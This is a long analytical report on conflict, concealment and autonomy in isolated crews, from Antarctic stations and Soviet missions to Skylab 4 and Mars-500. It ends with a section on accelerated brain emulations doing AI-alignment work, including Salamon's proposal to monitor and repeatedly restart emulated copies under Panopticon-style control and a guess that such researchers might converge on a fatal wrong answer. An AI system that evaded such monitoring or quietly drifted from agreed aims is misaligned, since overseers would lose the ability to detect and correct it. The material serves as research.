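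*Informal Social Roles and the Evolution and Stability of Social Networks* (Johnson, Palinkas and Boster) recommends crew members with similar backgrounds, which leave fewer lines along which a crew can split, but different informal roles. An informal role is a part that someone plays without being appointed to it, such as peacemaker, party organiser or clown. Five excellent natural leaders may still make a bad crew, because they compete for the same role. By inference, a crew made of copies of one person would share a background but lack the variety of roles.

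The three researchers studied three winter crews at the American South Pole station, each isolated for about nine months. Crew members rated how much they interacted with one another and matched their colleagues to eleven roles, whose names came from interviews with people who had wintered before. The crews developed very differently, even though the station, the work and the length of the winter were much the same each time.

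In one winter (year A), more than two-thirds of the crew named the same man as the clown. In July he linked the tradespeople to the scientists, whom the tradespeople called "beakers", and he also had ties to people who otherwise kept to themselves. Three other crew members organised dinners, dance lessons and sports competitions, and this crew had more leisure events than either of the other two crews.

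Year C had only one such organiser. This person connected scientists and tradespeople early in the winter, but withdrew from most social life around midwinter because of harassment, mainly by one crew member. Nobody took over, and by the end of the winter the crew had broken into subgroups, divided mainly between science and trades. Johnson and colleagues conclude that a crew needs several people who can fill this role, so that it survives the loss of one.

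A panel would struggle to select for this kind of informal role. Johnson and colleagues also describe an Alaskan fishing camp where sixteen boat captains lived in two bunkhouses. When a strike over prices took up two weeks of a four-week season, one captain became the camp's jester and brought both bunkhouses together, at one point for his own mock funeral on the tundra. He had no relatives in the group and didn't mind being the butt of jokes. He was also the worst fisherman there, so anyone choosing captains by their catches would have rejected him first. The role disappeared when fishing began, though the other captains rewarded him with surplus fish for the rest of the season.

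Leadership poses a similar problem. An agency appoints the station manager, but the crew decides whom to follow and may choose someone else. According to Johnson, Boster and Palinkas (2000), cliques developed where a crew lacked important informal roles and did not agree on who filled them, especially on who led the work.

Palinkas compared the moods of three South Pole crews, probably the same ones. One crew had three cliques of five, named after the places where they spent their free time (the biomedical area, the library and the bar), and six people who belonged to none. In the most cohesive crew, sixteen people formed a core, five had looser ties to it and six were more independent. The crew with cliques was more tense, depressed and angry than the most cohesive one, and the third crew, which had a mixed structure, fell in between.

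This is weak evidence that cliques make people unhappy. It comes from a comparison of three crews that differed in more than their structure. The difference in mood lasted all winter, so unhappy people may have formed the cliques. A single harasser could also have caused both the cliques and the unhappiness.

### Three missions to Soviet space stations

Accounts of crew conflict often begin with Soyuz 21. Boris Volynov and Vitaly Zholobov flew to the Salyut 5 station in July 1976 and returned after 49 days, earlier than planned. About six weeks in, an alarm sounded and the station temporarily lost power. Zholobov's health then deteriorated, and he could do little of his share of the work.

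Accounts disagree about the cause. Some mention an acrid smell that the men took for leaking propellant, others a psychological collapse or bad relations between the two. The next crew to board, in February 1977, wore breathing masks, tested the air and found it clean. That does not prove the air was clean six months earlier, though some writers have inferred from it that the smell was imaginary. No selection method would have helped if fumes made Zholobov ill. A long rehearsal as a pair might have revealed whether the two men could live together, but the evidence that they quarrelled is too thin to say that selectors missed anything.

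Anatoly Berezovoy and Valentin Lebedev spent 211 days aboard Salyut 7 in 1982, a record at the time. Lebedev's published diary describes tension between them, including a July entry about the two men passing each other in silence, both offended. The popular claim that they hardly spoke for months is probably exaggerated, because they also made a spacewalk that July, received two visiting crews and finished the mission, all of which required cooperation. The diary is also one man's account, written while he was annoyed. Both men were evidently fit for the job, so a selection panel would have been wrong to reject either on his own record. It might at most have paired them differently.

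The 1985 Salyut 7 mission probably ended early because of illness, not conflict. Vladimir Vasyutin, the commander, fell ill that autumn, and he and his two crewmates returned in November, months ahead of schedule. Some lists of psychological failures in space include the flight and attribute its early end to depression. The more usual explanation is an infection with a high fever, generally identified as prostatitis, and several accounts claim that he had symptoms before launch and hid them. If so, a medical examination could have caught the problem only if he had reported his symptoms or the doctors had checked for that condition. Low mood would be unsurprising in a feverish man whose illness was ending his crew's mission, but it would not have caused the early return.

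### A New Year's party in Moscow

SFINCSS-99 simulated life on an international space station. Russia's Institute of Biomedical Problems ran it in connected chambers in Moscow in 1999 and 2000. Four Russian men were to stay for 240 days, while other crews joined them for shorter periods. By New Year's Eve 1999, the Russians had been inside for about six months. An international crew of four, including the Canadian health researcher Judith Lapierre, had been inside for about one month.

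During the celebrations, two of the Russians had a fight that left blood on the walls. Lapierre said the Russian commander tried to pull her out of view of the cameras and kissed her despite her protests. The organisers attributed the trouble to cultural differences. The crews later closed the hatch between their chambers, and a Japanese participant left the experiment early.

Nobody seriously disputes that the fight happened, and "cultural differences" explain little about it, since both men were Russian. People disagreed mainly about how to describe the kiss: Lapierre called it harassment, while some on the Russian side treated it as a misunderstanding at a party. Women who had worked with the commander might have been able to warn a selection panel, but there is no public evidence of earlier complaints. The organisers had better opportunities after selection, when they could have agreed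 rules of conduct with everyone before connecting the two crews, and separated the commander from Lapierre as soon as she complained.

### Three Antarctic stations

On 9 October 2018, at Russia's Bellingshausen station, the engineer Sergei Savitsky allegedly stabbed the welder Oleg Beloguzov. Newspapers around the world soon reported that Beloguzov had kept revealing the endings of Savitsky's library books. Hindustan Times' *Too much time with colleagues can sour social interaction* still repeated this in 2026, though as an allegation.

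The motive was never established. *Вчених евакуювали з Антарктиди через збройний напад*, an article in the Ukrainian magazine Focus, gives two versions, one about the books and one in which Beloguzov had been taunting Savitsky. It also mentions months of conflict between them. Beloguzov recovered after treatment in Chile, and a Russian court closed the case in 2019 after the two men reconciled, so neither version was tested at trial. The book story has probably lasted because it is absurd and easy to remember. If the conflict did go on for months, a station leader had far more chance of noticing it than a selection panel that saw the men before they knew each other.

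South Africa's SANAE IV station, about 4,000 kilometres from Cape Town, had a team of nine in early 2025. In March the South African *Sunday Times* published an email in which a team member accused a colleague of assaulting the leader, and of threatening to kill and sexually assaulting another person. The government department that runs the station confirmed an alleged assault on the leader, which it said followed a dispute over a change to the work schedule. It rejected the reports of sexual assault but said it was investigating sexual harassment. It also said the accused man had apologised in writing and agreed to further psychological evaluation.

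An anonymous email and statements from an employer with a reputation to protect are weak evidence of what happened. The department said everyone on the team had passed background checks and a psychological assessment, so if the assault happened, screening did not prevent it. The alleged victim was the leader, who would normally have dealt with an assault.

The record is fuller for South Korea's Jang Bogo station, where 18 people were living on 13 April 2026. That evening a man in his fifties threatened colleagues with a weapon. 김's report for the broadcaster SBS, *철판 갈아 50cm 흉기 만들었다*, describes people fleeing from dinner as the alarm went off and says he held the blade to a crew member's neck. Station leaders calmed him and took the weapon, and nobody was hurt.

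Accounts of his intentions changed. Seoul Shinmun's *남극기지서 대원이 흉기 난동* (2026) reported on 12 May that he had grievances against some colleagues and acted on impulse. On 28 May, prosecutors charged him with preparing to commit murder. They allege that he made a 47-centimetre blade from sheet steel in the station workshop, then went looking for two colleagues he had been in conflict with, according to The Korea Herald's *Antarctic researcher made 47-centimeter blade before threats*. inews24's *남북극 고립지에서 발생하는 사건 사고* (2026) reports that he was still on trial on 23 September.

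The two versions have different implications for selection. A panel might find signs of a violent temper in a candidate's past, but a plan against two particular people could hardly exist before the candidate knew them. Either way, the station needed a way to deal with the conflict before April. After the incident, the operator immediately separated the man from the others but could not fly him out until 7 May, so the crew spent 24 days in a small station with him.

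The Korea Polar Research Institute, which runs the station, promised stricter screening and better handling of disputes. It also said it had arranged counselling immediately, but Yoon Ki-beom, a psychiatrist who heads South Korea's polar medicine society, told inews24 that the counselling began a week later. He wants a standing committee of about eight people, including outside specialists and someone with the authority to act, to investigate such cases from the start. His proposal seems more useful than stricter screening because it would help with crew members who are already at the station.

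### A winter at Concordia

Cases that reach the newspapers are rare. Palinkas counted 44 year-round Antarctic stations around 2000. If each housed about twenty people, the nine winters from 2018 to 2026 would add up to about 8,000 individual stays. Even if ten cases of violence went unreported for each of these three reported cases, about one stay in 240 would have involved violence. Ordinary friction affects far more people, and a study published in May 2026 followed it through a winter.

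Cantisani, Schmutz and colleagues (2026), in *Social interactions in isolated, confined, and extreme environments*, studied a crew of twelve at Concordia during a ten-month mission. In months 1, 3, 6 and 9, they asked everyone to wear a small chest sensor for two weeks, except at night. These sensors recorded when two people were face to face within about 1.5 metres, and sensors on the walls recorded which room they were in. At the end of each fortnight, the crew answered questions about loneliness, mistrust, cohesion, conflict and their own performance. Two members left for medical reasons after the first round and were replaced.

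| Measure | Scale | Average change from one survey to the next | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loneliness | 20 to 80 | +2.42 | 0.85 to 4.01 |
| Belief that others are watching or gossiping | 16 to 80 | +1.35 | 0.07 to 3.11 |
| Belief that others mean harm | 16 to 80 | +2.35 | 0.33 to 4.52 |
| Team conflict | 1 to 5 | +0.35 | 0.19 to 0.53 |
| Team cohesion | 1 to 5 | −0.42 | −0.59 to −0.27 |
| Own performance | 1 to 5 | −0.24 | −0.48 to −0.07 |

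Over the three intervals between surveys, conflict rose by about one point on a five-point scale, and cohesion fell by slightly more. These are large changes for a crew that had passed medical and psychological screening.

The evidence on mistrust is weaker than the table suggests. A simpler analysis found no significant change over the winter in either form of mistrust. The researchers then noticed a jump between months 3 and 6 in the graphs and tested it. The average score for suspecting gossip had risen from 18.5 to 22.4, with a reported *p*-value of 0.03. That value matches a one-sided test, and the usual two-sided test gives about 0.06. The spread of the scores also more than doubled, so some people became much more suspicious while others barely changed. The jump remained significant when the researchers excluded one person who scored in the severe range on both kinds of mistrust.

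When crew members spent more time near others than they usually did, they tended to report more conflict and mistrust, less cohesion and worse performance. Jan Schmutz told Hindustan Times that he suspected a lack of privacy was the cause. Cantisani and colleagues also point out that the sensors record an argument and a friendly chat in the same way, that lonely people may seek company without getting what they need from it, and that some contact is just work.

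The paper is also inconsistent about the sensor data, reporting in its results section that daily contact between people fell from month 1 to month 9 but saying in its discussion that contact tended to increase. If contact fell while conflict rose, one would expect a negative correlation over time, but the study found a positive one. Missing data may partly explain this. Individual people's sensors recorded no contact on about 40 per cent of days, and the station doctor thought that some of the crew had deliberately taken theirs off while keeping to themselves. The data may therefore omit the people under most strain just when they withdrew. The correlations also use 48 observations from about a dozen people, which provide much less information than observations from 48 separate people would.

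The crew was mostly French and Italian, and people increasingly spent time with others of their own nationality, especially by month 9. Nationality overlapped with language and perhaps with occupation, so the study cannot show which of them divided the crew. Speaking a second language all day is tiring, and after eight months people may have wanted to make jokes without translating them. It is also unclear whether the division did harm. If contact was causing conflict, keeping to smaller groups may have prevented some quarrels.

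Cantisani and colleagues acknowledge that a study of one crew provides only one data point about how crews behave. The South Pole winters turned out very differently, which is a good reason not to expect every crew to develop as Concordia's did.

### Does morale fall in the third quarter?

Robert Bechtel and Amy Berning proposed in 1991 that morale drops just after the middle of a period of isolation, when people realise they are only halfway through. They predicted the drop would come in the third quarter whether a mission lasts three months or twelve. The idea appears often in writing about astronauts, but the evidence for it is mixed.

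Among these studies, Palinkas reports the best support for a low point in the third quarter of the winter. At the South Pole between 1991 and 1994, moods were worse from July to October than from March to June, but they were about equally bad in the third and fourth quarters. A third-quarter low point would require some recovery in the fourth. Elsewhere in the same paper, Palinkas describes the usual winter symptoms (depression, irritability, sleeplessness and poor concentration) as peaking at midwinter, easing in the third quarter and getting worse again at the end, which is nearly the reverse of what the theory predicts.

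Antarctica is also a bad place to test for a third-quarter decline. The halfway point of isolation at the South Pole falls close to midwinter, so crews spend the third quarter in darkness, which can affect mood by itself. Space stations do not have this problem, and Nick Kanas and his colleagues found no general third-quarter decline among crews on Mir or the International Space Station.

The Concordia study cannot settle whether crews do worse in the third quarter, because only one of its four surveys, in month 6, fell in that quarter, and the changes in the table come from fitting a straight line, which cannot show a dip and a recovery. The dates of the incidents do not support a third-quarter dip either. The SANAE IV complaint came when the team still had most of its stay ahead, and the Jang Bogo threat came early in the winter. An agency would do better to check on a crew throughout its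 stay than to focus on one quarter.

### The person, the combination and the situation

Imagining other crews helps to separate the causes of a conflict. If the same person would have caused trouble in most crews, the cause is mainly that person. If both people would have managed with other partners, the cause is the combination. If most crews would have had trouble in those conditions, the cause is the situation. Selecting individuals helps mainly with the first kind of conflict. For the second, an agency has to change who goes with whom, and for the third, how people live and what they can do about a dispute.

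| Case | Pointing to the person | Pointing to the combination | Pointing to the situation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soyuz 21 | Zholobov's illness | Disputed reports of bad relations | Power failure, possible fumes |
| Salyut 7, 1982 | Little | Mutual irritation in the diary | Seven months in shared quarters |
| Salyut 7, 1985 | Infection, perhaps hidden | Little | No hospital within reach |
| SFINCSS-99 | The commander's alleged conduct | Crews with no agreed rules | Organisers slow to act |
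| Bellingshausen | The alleged stabbing | Months of conflict | No easy way to keep apart |
| SANAE IV | Alleged assault and threats | Dispute with the leader | Leader unable to act as a neutral party |
| Jang Bogo | The alleged plan | Conflict with two colleagues | No flight out for 24 days |
| Concordia, 2026 study | One person's severe mistrust | Division by nationality | Decline across much of the crew |

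Nearly every row has an entry in more than one column, partly because the evidence is poor and partly because the causes combine. Most difficult colleagues do not make a weapon, and people can usually tolerate one if they can go home in the evening.

People tend to blame conflicts on an individual, who can be identified and sent home. To check whether that person was at fault, an agency would need to see how the same people did in different crews. If three successive station leaders found someone impossible to work with, that person is probably the cause, but one terrible winter between two good ones may have been due to the rest of the crew. Station leaders' reports on returning winterers, like those the Australian programme collected, could provide such a record, but most astronauts fly too few long missions to have one.

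Even a candidate with a good record may not have been tested in the situation that matters. In 1984, according to Focus, the doctor at Argentina's Almirante Brown station reportedly set fire to it after learning that he would have to stay for another winter. An American ship rescued everyone. Most people would not respond to that news by burning down their only shelter, so something about him must be part of the explanation. But if the report is right, he had coped until his stay was extended, and a panel that asked only whether he could last one winter might reasonably have said yes.

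## Autonomy and friction with mission control

Crews quarrel with the people who direct them as well as with one another. These disputes matter more on a distant mission, because the crew can't get quick answers from Earth and has to decide more for itself, and people on Earth have fewer chances to notice that something is wrong.

### What a 44-minute wait does

The distance between Earth and Mars varies from roughly 55 million to 400 million kilometres, so a radio message travelling at the speed of light takes between 3 and 22 minutes to arrive. An answer therefore comes 6 to 44 minutes after the question, plus the time the other side takes to prepare it. About every 26 months the Sun comes between the two planets, and controllers stop sending most commands to spacecraft at Mars for around two weeks.

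With a wait of 44 minutes, ten questions that each depend on the last answer would take more than seven hours. People would adapt by sending several questions at once and guessing what the other side would ask next. It would be harder to adapt to not hearing the other person's reaction right away. If a tired astronaut sends a curt message, she can't hear the controller go quiet, so she doesn't know to apologise at once. The offended reply arrives 44 minutes later, when she may be busy with something else.

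In a fast emergency, controllers on Earth can't help at all. If the failed pump in the earlier example made the cabin overheat in fifteen minutes, that would happen seven minutes before the first report reached Earth. In a slower emergency, such as a small leak, controllers have time to help, but if they need ten minutes to work out their advice, the readings behind it will be 54 minutes old when the crew receives it. If the crew has closed a valve in the meantime, the advice may be wrong. Controllers would do better to send conditional instructions ("if the pressure is still falling, close the second valve") than fixed orders.

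Space station crews can consult a flight surgeon on the ground, but Giguère, Marois and colleagues (2026), in *Space exploration and lifestyle medicine*, expect crews on longer voyages to manage more of their own health.

A distant crew will not necessarily be on bad terms with Earth. The most famous dispute between a crew and mission control took place in low orbit, where the signal delay was negligible.

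### Skylab 4 and the story of the strike

Gerald Carr, Edward Gibson and William Pogue were the last crew of Skylab, NASA's first space station, and lived aboard for 84 days from 16 November 1973. None of them had been to space before. According to Astronomy's *Was there really a “mutiny” aboard the Skylab space station?*, the previous crew had been so productive that it asked for more to do. NASA's *The Real Story of the Skylab 4 “Strike” in Space* acknowledges that planners scheduled the new crew as if they had already adapted to weightlessness. The planners had also added exercise, medical tests and observations of a comet, some of which the crew had little time to train for.

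Trust between the crew and mission control suffered on the first evening. American Spacecraft's *The Last Mission*, which reproduces a chapter of NASA's official history of Skylab, describes how Pogue vomited and his crewmates discussed whether to report it. Gibson feared that the doctors would overreact. He thought every manager at NASA would privately want them to keep quiet, and liked the idea of throwing the vomit bag down the rubbish airlock. They kept the bag but reported only that Pogue felt sick. They had forgotten that a tape recorder was running. Controllers read the transcript the next day, and Alan Shepard, the head of the Astronaut Office, reprimanded the crew over the public radio channel.

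Carr was now even less willing to admit on that channel, where reporters could hear him, that his crew was falling behind. The astronauts complained instead to a second recorder, whose tapes Houston took almost a day to transcribe. Their most candid messages were thus delayed much longer than those of a crew at Mars would be. Early in the mission, Carr explained on the recorder that the crew had planned to start slowly but had let itself be rushed. The planners missed his point. On 20 December, Gibson called his time aboard "a 33-day fire drill" and said that from then on he would take as long as he needed to do each job properly.

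The workload was too heavy. Robert Parker, the mission's programme scientist, had told researchers to expect about 30 hours of experiment work a day from the three men combined. He found that the crew could do no more than about 25, and around the end of the first month he cut the load by about 15 per cent, which would have brought it close to that limit.

Just after Christmas, Carr recorded a six-minute request for a frank talk. On the evening of 30 December, he and his crewmates spent 55 minutes, including a long gap in radio coverage, discussing the schedule with the astronaut Richard Truly in Houston. They asked for protected days off, quiet time before bed and the freedom to do less urgent jobs when it suited them. Truly said mission control had not known that Carr meant to work more slowly than the previous crew. Carr had been worrying that his crew was behind, but Truly told them that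 the two crews had achieved about the same amount between the 15th and 30th days of their missions.

The claim that the crew went on strike appeared in 1976, when the journalist Henry Cooper wrote in *The New Yorker* that the three men had stopped work for a day about halfway through the mission. A 1980 Harvard Business School case study, which drew heavily on Cooper's book, dated the strike to 27 December and added that the crew had turned off the radio. NASA later compared the story with transcripts of the crew's conversations with the ground and the public commentary on the mission.

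| Date | What might have looked like a strike | What the crew did |
|---|---|---|
| 25 December | No contact for a whole orbit, because no tracking station was in range | A seven-hour spacewalk |
| 26 December | A day off | Took the day off as planned, but still observed the Sun and spoke to scientists |
| 27 December | The date in the Harvard case | Medical tests, 7.5 hours of solar observations and three television broadcasts |
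| 28 December | A tracking station failed to make contact | More tests, and a televised talk with the comet's discoverer |
| 10 January | A day off | Took the day off as planned; Gibson watched the Sun for most of it |

Gibson told the BBC, in *Skylab*, that the tired crew had a mix-up one day and nobody listened to the ground for a whole orbit, about 90 minutes. He remembered the word "strike" spreading immediately through the control room and into the news. NASA, however, found no mention of a strike in newspapers or trade journals from December 1973. The National Space Society's *Space Myths Busted* quotes Carr as saying that they "just had to take a day off", which sounds more like the crew's own decision than a scheduled rest. Both astronauts may have been combining separate events many years later.

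The crew almost certainly did not strike. Cooper cited no source for the claim, and although NASA has an obvious interest in denying a mutiny, it published the transcripts soon after the flight, so anyone could have checked them. The closest the crew came to defiance was Gibson's statement of 20 December, in which he rejected the timetable because he wanted better data.

NASA may exaggerate how much the conversation changed. It writes that the crew's productivity "remarkably increased" afterwards, and the crew did complete more science than planned. But according to the official history, they were already keeping up with their work in the second half of December, after Parker's cut and a month's practice in weightlessness. Members of the control team later played down the conversation's importance. The conversation clearly improved morale, but its effect on output is uncertain.

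### Five hundred and twenty days in Moscow

The Mars-500 project provides counts of such disputes rather than anecdotes. Three Russians, two Europeans and a Chinese man, aged 27 to 38, entered sealed chambers in Moscow on 3 June 2010 and came out on 4 November 2011. They simulated a flight to Mars, a month in orbit there with walks on an imitation surface, and the journey home. The crew could communicate with the outside only by email or video message, with a delay of up to 20 minutes, according to *Progressive Adaptation in Physical Activity and Neuromuscular Performance during 520d Confinement*. The delays began on day 54 and ended on day 470.

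Basner, Dinges and colleagues (2014), in *Psychological and Behavioral Changes during Confinement in a 520-Day Simulated Interplanetary Mission*, asked each man once a week whether he had been in conflict with a crewmate or with mission control. The men completed all 444 questionnaires and reported 41 conflicts with mission control and eight with one another. Of the 41, 23 came before the Mars phase and 12 after it, which leaves about six for the month at Mars, roughly twice the earlier monthly rate. Contact with the ground and critical remarks also increased during the simulated landing.

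That last detail makes the decline in conflicts harder to interpret. The crew may have been getting on better with controllers, or they may have had fewer chances to argue because they exchanged fewer messages. The delay may have caused some of the friction, but with only one crew and no comparison group, the study can't show how much.

The ratio of five to one may also exaggerate how peaceful life was inside. A man who has to live with five others for another year has good reason not to call an argument a conflict, but he risks little by complaining about an official outside. The psychiatrist Nick Kanas has argued that crews displace tension by directing anger about life on board at mission control. He and his colleagues found signs of this among crews on Mir and the International Space Station. If the same thing happened in Moscow, some of the complaints about mission control were really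 about life inside.

Two of the six men reported 85 per cent of the conflicts. One of them also reported symptoms of depression in 93 per cent of weeks, though usually too few to count as even mild depression. The other slept worse as the mission went on, averaged about six and a half hours a night, and made 64 per cent of the crew's lapses on an attention test. Another man napped during the day and a fourth drifted onto a 25-hour cycle, so for a fifth of the mission at least one of these two was asleep while the rest of the crew was awake, or awake while the rest slept. Only the remaining two showed neither disturbed behaviour nor distress, and they were the men their crewmates most often named as the people they talked to.

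These differences were fairly stable. On average, lasting differences between the men accounted for 55 per cent of the variation in their answers about mood, stress, health and tiredness. Most problems appeared early, so Basner and colleagues suggest that a much shorter confinement might be enough to identify vulnerable people. If they are right, a trial of a few months could reveal problems that a week in a chamber would miss. But the study shows only that a man's early weeks inside resembled his later ones, not that vulnerable men could have been identified before confinement began.

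The depressed man may also have been the most honest. Before the mission, he scored 25 out of 100 on a scale that measures how far people exaggerate their good qualities, while the others scored between 56 and 81. Some of the others may have had similar symptoms and not reported them. Underreporting can't explain all the differences, because the man with insomnia scored 81 and still reported about a third of the conflicts.

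### Letting the crew plan its own work

Basner and colleagues thought giving a crew more autonomy might reduce its conflicts with mission control. Kanas and colleagues had already tried this in an undersea habitat, at a research camp in the Canadian Arctic and in a 105-day rehearsal for Mars-500. In each setting they compared periods when controllers set most of the schedule with periods when the crew planned more of its own work. They reported in 2010 that the crews liked having more control and achieved their goals, with no sign of harm. But in the 105-day study, some people in mission control became anxious and confused about what their job now was.

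The results are encouraging, but the groups were small and the missions short. In the 105-day study, the period of high autonomy came last, when the men had learned the work and could look forward to going home. That alone might have improved their mood. The controllers' confusion is easier to attribute to the crew's greater autonomy, since the controllers had less to do and knew less about what the crew was doing.

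Crews in SIRIUS, another series of simulations at the Moscow institute, gradually contacted the ground less, except around important events such as a simulated landing. Natalia Supolkina, Vadim Gushchin and their colleagues, who studied missions of 17 days and four months, reported in 2021 that crew members' ways of communicating also became more alike and that the crews seemed to grow more cohesive. The researchers saw this as partly healthy, since a crew on its way to Mars has to solve its own problems, but warned that controllers who hear less have more trouble understanding what a crew needs.

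*When people start getting real* (Landon, Miller and colleagues, 2024) reports that the longest communication delay in the four-month mission, SIRIUS-19, was only five minutes each way. The delay alone is therefore unlikely to explain why the crew wrote less. People also run out of questions as they learn a job, and may run out of things to say.

NASA's CHAPEA missions (Crew Health and Performance Exploration Analog) may provide better evidence. Each one puts four volunteers in a habitat in Houston for 378 days, with delayed communication. The first crew came out in July 2024. The second went in on 19 October 2025 and is due to leave on 31 October 2026, so results from the whole mission are not yet available. Even when both missions are complete, two crews of four will be a very small sample. To learn about autonomy, researchers will also need the controllers' records and opinions, not only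 the crews'.

### Independence, resentment and drift

A crew may stop asking Earth for permission because the mission requires it, or because the crew is angry with the people in charge but still wants the mission to succeed. Its members may also have begun to pursue a different goal together from the one they agreed to, without telling anyone. This last case is the most dangerous because nobody in a cohesive crew objects.

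Counting messages can't distinguish these possibilities. The signs below are inferences from the cases above, and nobody has tested them as a set.

| What to check | Useful independence | Resentment | Shared drift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Messages | Fewer questions, but full reports of important decisions | Frequent criticism, or pointed silence | Fewer reports, with important decisions left out |
| Orders the crew dislikes | Gives reasons and proposes an alternative | Complains, then obeys or openly refuses | Agrees, then does something else |
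| Bad news | Arrives early and without prompting | Arrives with blame attached | Controllers learn of it from another source |
| Private interviews | Members explain decisions in their own words and admit disagreements | Some members are much angrier than others | Members give the same vague account |
| The agreed aims | Unchanged | Unchanged, though the crew disputes the methods | Replaced or quietly dropped |

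Any one of these signs can be misleading. On Skylab, controllers learned about Pogue's vomiting from a recorder the crew had forgotten, which is a sign of drift. Yet the three men still wanted to complete the mission and had persuaded themselves that a small deception would help. They had been in orbit for less than a day, so the incident does show how easily colleagues can agree to hide something. Pagnini and colleagues list as an open question what makes crews comply with systems for reporting safety-critical information, such as medicine use.

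It can also be unclear who has drifted. Skylab's planners wanted as many hours of science as possible, while the astronauts thought their job was to produce good data. The planners had raised their expectations after the previous crew's success, so a controller who judged Carr's crew by the new schedule would have thought them too slow, though the crew had never meant to work at that pace. To detect drift fairly, an agency would need to write down the mission's aims and priorities beforehand and record every change either side makes to them.

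Some measures of a healthy crew would miss drift. Landon and colleagues developed a survey on whether crewmates are tidy and considerate, and whether a person would want to fly with the same crew again. A crew that got along well but had abandoned its mission could get full marks. In *Wireless Monitoring of Changes in Crew Relations during Long-Duration Mission Simulation*, Johannes, Sitev and colleagues (2015) tested sensors with the same limitation on the Mars-500 crew. They added up how long each of the 15 possible pairs of men spent near each other and divided the total by the maximum possible. In the men's free time, this index correlated at 0.35 to 0.55 with their choices of companions for a future mission or holiday. The index might show that one man was becoming isolated, but not whether the crew was still following the plan.

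Checking the work itself would be more informative. Controllers could compare a crew's reports with instrument readings, or ask for the reasons behind a few randomly chosen decisions. Frequent checks would take up the crew's time and could create the resentment that controllers were trying to detect, so it would help if the crew and controllers agreed on the checks before departure.

### What did most to help

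The evidence is strongest, though still not very strong, for changing how crews and controllers communicate and plan. On Skylab, three astronauts got on much better with their control team after the two groups discussed the schedule openly, though practice and a lighter workload also helped. Kanas's crews were happier when they planned more of their own work. Neither improvement required choosing different crew members.

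The Skylab crew needed a way to admit problems without the press reporting them. NASA had a private line, but had restricted it to real emergencies after an earlier commander's use of it caused an argument within the agency. The controllers also held back, and Parker recalled that nobody who spoke to the crew ever suggested it was doing less than a great job. A private weekly conversation about workload might therefore have led the crew and controllers to discuss the dispute openly in November.

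Training could have helped by letting the crew and controllers get to know each other. Carr's crew had worked little with its flight controllers before launch, so the controllers did not know that Carr, unlike some other commanders, rarely complained until things were bad. Basner and colleagues also recommend involving controllers more in a crew's training. WHYY's *Houston, we have a people problem* credits the Skylab dispute with alerting NASA to the need for people skills. However, no study of these crews compares controllers who trained with a crew to those who did not.

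The case for selection rests mainly on Mars-500, where crew members differed widely and the differences lasted. An agency might reasonably prefer more people like the two men who stayed well throughout. But all six had passed selection, and rejecting those who later reported the most trouble would have excluded the man who seemed least inclined to make himself look good. Pete Conrad, who commanded the first Skylab crew, told Houston promptly when it pushed him too hard, and his crew avoided a long dispute. A panel that prefers candidates who never complain could choose a crew that hides its problems from mission control.

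## What an isolated, accelerated emulation would face

A job analysis relies on people who have done similar work, and nobody has ever been an emulation. The tasks below therefore come from a handful of proposals that describe what emulations would do. Every claim about how an emulation would feel or behave is inference, whether it comes from the proposers, their critics or a comparison with human crews.

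### Four proposals, four jobs

Salamon's talk *Whole Brain Emulation, as a platform for creating safe AGI*, based on joint work with Carl Shulman, starts from an arms race to build powerful AI. She notes that the United States was four years ahead of the next country in building a nuclear bomb. If the leader of an AI race reached emulation first with a similar lead, and could run its emulations 100 to 1,000 times faster than people, they would have 400 to 4,000 subjective years to design safety measures. The project could also "test and retest" someone by restarting the copy from the same saved state, then put the copy in a narrowly defined role. Salamon compares this to the Panopticon, a prison in which a guard can watch any inmate at any time, and adds that moral objections might rule it out.

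*Does davidad's uploading moonshot work?*, a dialogue from 2023, discusses a plan that David Dalrymple, known as davidad, thought might produce human emulations before 2040, given unlimited funding. Emulated alignment researchers would then continue their usual work, only faster. The dialogue is mostly about microscopes and brain tissue, but readers argued about the job. One thought that a community of ordinary researchers could solve alignment in a hundred years. Another guessed that the community would settle on a plausible-sounding wrong answer and kill everyone at the end of the century. If the second reader is right, the job needs people who can still doubt an answer that all their colleagues accepted decades ago, which is a different quality from endurance.

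*A formalization of indirect normativity* (Christiano, 2012) describes what may be the loneliest job. A mathematical model of one person's brain gets an imaginary environment with an unlimited computer, thinks for as long as it needs, and decides what an AI should value. The AI doesn't have to run the model to reason about what the person would conclude, just as a mathematician can reason about a number too large to calculate. Christiano offered this as the first precise goal that would not obviously lead to terrible results, but he did not consider it an adequate way to control AI.

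In *The Age of Em*, the economist Robin Hanson (2016) imagines an economy of emulations and expects short-lived copies called "spurs" to do most of its work. A spur starts at the beginning of a working day and ends or retires by its close. Many of its tasks would take a subjective hour, which is 3.6 seconds of ordinary time at Hanson's typical speed-up of 1,000. Hanson told Klein (2016), in *Q&A With Robin Hanson*, that emulations that ran for longer would have a useful career of perhaps a subjective century.

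Someone ideal for one of these jobs could be hopeless at another. A spur has to care about a task whose results it will never see, but it doesn't have to live with the same crew for eight months. Christiano's thinker might have to stay sane and honest for centuries.

### A minute at 1,000 times normal speed

The table shows how much time an emulation would live through at three speeds. Five times normal speed is the rough ceiling from the sceptical 2026 memo, and the other two are the ends of Salamon's range.

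| Ordinary time | At 5 times | At 100 times | At 1,000 times |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.6 seconds | 13 seconds | 4 minutes | 43 minutes |
| 1 minute | 5 minutes | 1.7 hours | 17 hours |
| A night of 8 hours | 40 hours | 33 days | 11 months |
| 1 day | 5 days | 100 days | 2.7 years |
| 1 week | 5 weeks | 1.9 years | 19 years |
| 4 years | 20 years | 400 years | 4,000 years |

An emulation running at 1,000 times normal speed would experience the equivalent of a nine-month winter at Concordia in about six and a half hours, and of the 520-day Moscow simulation in half a day. A 2.6-second wait for a reply, about the time a radio signal takes to reach the Moon and return, would feel as long to it as waiting for a reply from Mars at its farthest. Most supervisors need more time than that just to read a question, so the emulation would wait longer still, even for a supervisor in the next room.

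Emulations running at the same speed could talk to each other normally if their hardware was close together. Hanson puts the limit for meeting in virtual reality at 15 kilometres for a speed-up of 1,000. Light makes the 30-kilometre round trip in a ten-thousandth of a second, which the emulations would experience as a tenth of a second, about a person's fastest reaction time.

Computers would seem slow as well. Salamon sees this as an advantage, because emulations could more easily keep track of the AI programs they were experimenting with. But it also means that computers would run for only four years during her 4,000 years of work. An emulation would wait 82 years for the result of an experiment that took a data centre a month. This suggests that a very high speed-up suits mathematics and philosophy much better than research that depends on training and observing AI systems.

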